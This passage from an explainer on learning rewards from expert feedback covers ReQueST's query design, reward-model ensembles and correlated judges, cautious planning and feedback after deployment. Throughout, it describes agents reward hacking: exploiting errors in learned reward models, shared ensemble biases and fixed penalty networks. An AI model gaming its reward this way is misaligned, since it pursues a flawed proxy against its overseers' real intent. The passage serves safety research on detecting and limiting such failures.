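ReQueST's high-reward questions address the unknown reward. Like envelope sampling, they show the expert what an agent would do if it followed the current reward model. In the two-dimensional square, this removed most of the false goals before deployment. Reddy and colleagues also compared all four kinds of question with random samples from the same simulator or, in the square, random positions. The designed questions led to a significantly better agent in the racing game and faster learning in the square, so at least part of ReQueST's advantage came from searching for informative questions.

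When the reward model overrates several behaviours by different amounts, a search for the single highest score keeps finding the worst error, and the others appear only after the expert has corrected that one. Dandapanthula and colleagues found that in such cases labelling the optimised model's usual outputs was not enough, and that the extra weight on rarer outputs was necessary.

Asking the expert about high-reward clips also can't reveal an error that appears only in conditions the simulator never produces. If every simulated road is grey, the expert will approve the clips and the reward model will keep relying on colour.

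### Ensembles

An ensemble helps with the part of the reward that the comments don't determine, because its networks' scores tend to differ there. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each of several language tasks. Their accuracy was almost identical (71.4% for summaries at one size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points). But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

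Averaging five models reduced reward hacking, and it worked better when the models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. ReQueST's networks all learn from the same labels and differ only in their random starting values, so they may share more errors than one would expect from the number of networks.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this matters. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

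J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four language-model judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The researchers measured errors against another model, whose own mistakes look like errors that all the judges share, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Combining judges helped modestly. In a test on school mathematics problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem and the judges picked one. Five judges together picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, 2.8 percentage points more than single judges did on average. The highest possible score was about 37%, the share of problems with a correct answer among the 32.

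Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores and disagreement alone can't reveal an error that every judge makes. Suppose all the networks overrate the ditch by 5. Accurate networks would give the same scores if the ditch were better by 5, so only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. Eisenstein and colleagues saw such shared errors in practice. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for quality wrote summaries that were too long, and the ensembles didn't prevent either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the resulting policy approaches the policy optimised for the ensemble's biased average.

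### Cautious planning

A cautious planner lowers the score of plans that the networks disagree about. Suppose four networks score one plan 9, 9, 1 and 1, and all score another plan 4. The first plan has the higher average, 5, but its standard deviation is 4. A planner that subtracts the standard deviation from the average scores the first plan 1 and the second 4, so it chooses the second.

This is mainly a defence against unknown unsafe states, because it can keep the agent out of places nobody has labelled. It can't distinguish an unfamiliar danger from an unfamiliar shortcut, and it offers no protection if all four networks give the ditch a 9. There is also little evidence that it improves on a plain average. Afrin and Shihab compared several ways of combining five judges, including one that penalised uncertainty, and none picked clearly better answers than the average.

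As a different form of caution, Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the data used for reward learning from the agent's later behaviour, and penalised the agent for behaviour that looked unlike the data. The agent did even worse, apparently because it found behaviour that this network misclassified too. Laidlaw and colleagues used a similar network successfully, but they kept retraining it on the agent's current behaviour, while Tien and colleagues left theirs fixed. This probably explains much of the difference, because an agent can exploit a fixed penalty learned from data just as it can exploit a learned reward.

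### Feedback after deployment

Continued feedback addresses distribution shift because the expert sees the situations the agent encounters. The data can then include snow-covered roads even if no simulator included them.

When a language model is trained against a fixed reward model, its true performance usually rises at first and then often falls as training continues, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested whether repeated rounds of new feedback prevent this decline, using a large reward model in place of people to give the feedback. The problem shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

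Tien and colleagues had less success over 50 rounds, each with comparisons that included ten new trajectories from the latest agent. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still behaved poorly. They kept the same agent and reward model between rounds, which may have preserved the original mistake. In the 2025 experiments, the most robust approach was to restart the agent from its base policy in every round.

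For irreversible errors, this feedback comes too late. It can also miss rare errors. If the robot falls once in a thousand trips and the expert reviews 100 of them, the expert has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fall. Near misses are more common than falls and do no damage, so it is probably better for the expert to review trips in which the robot came close to the edge.
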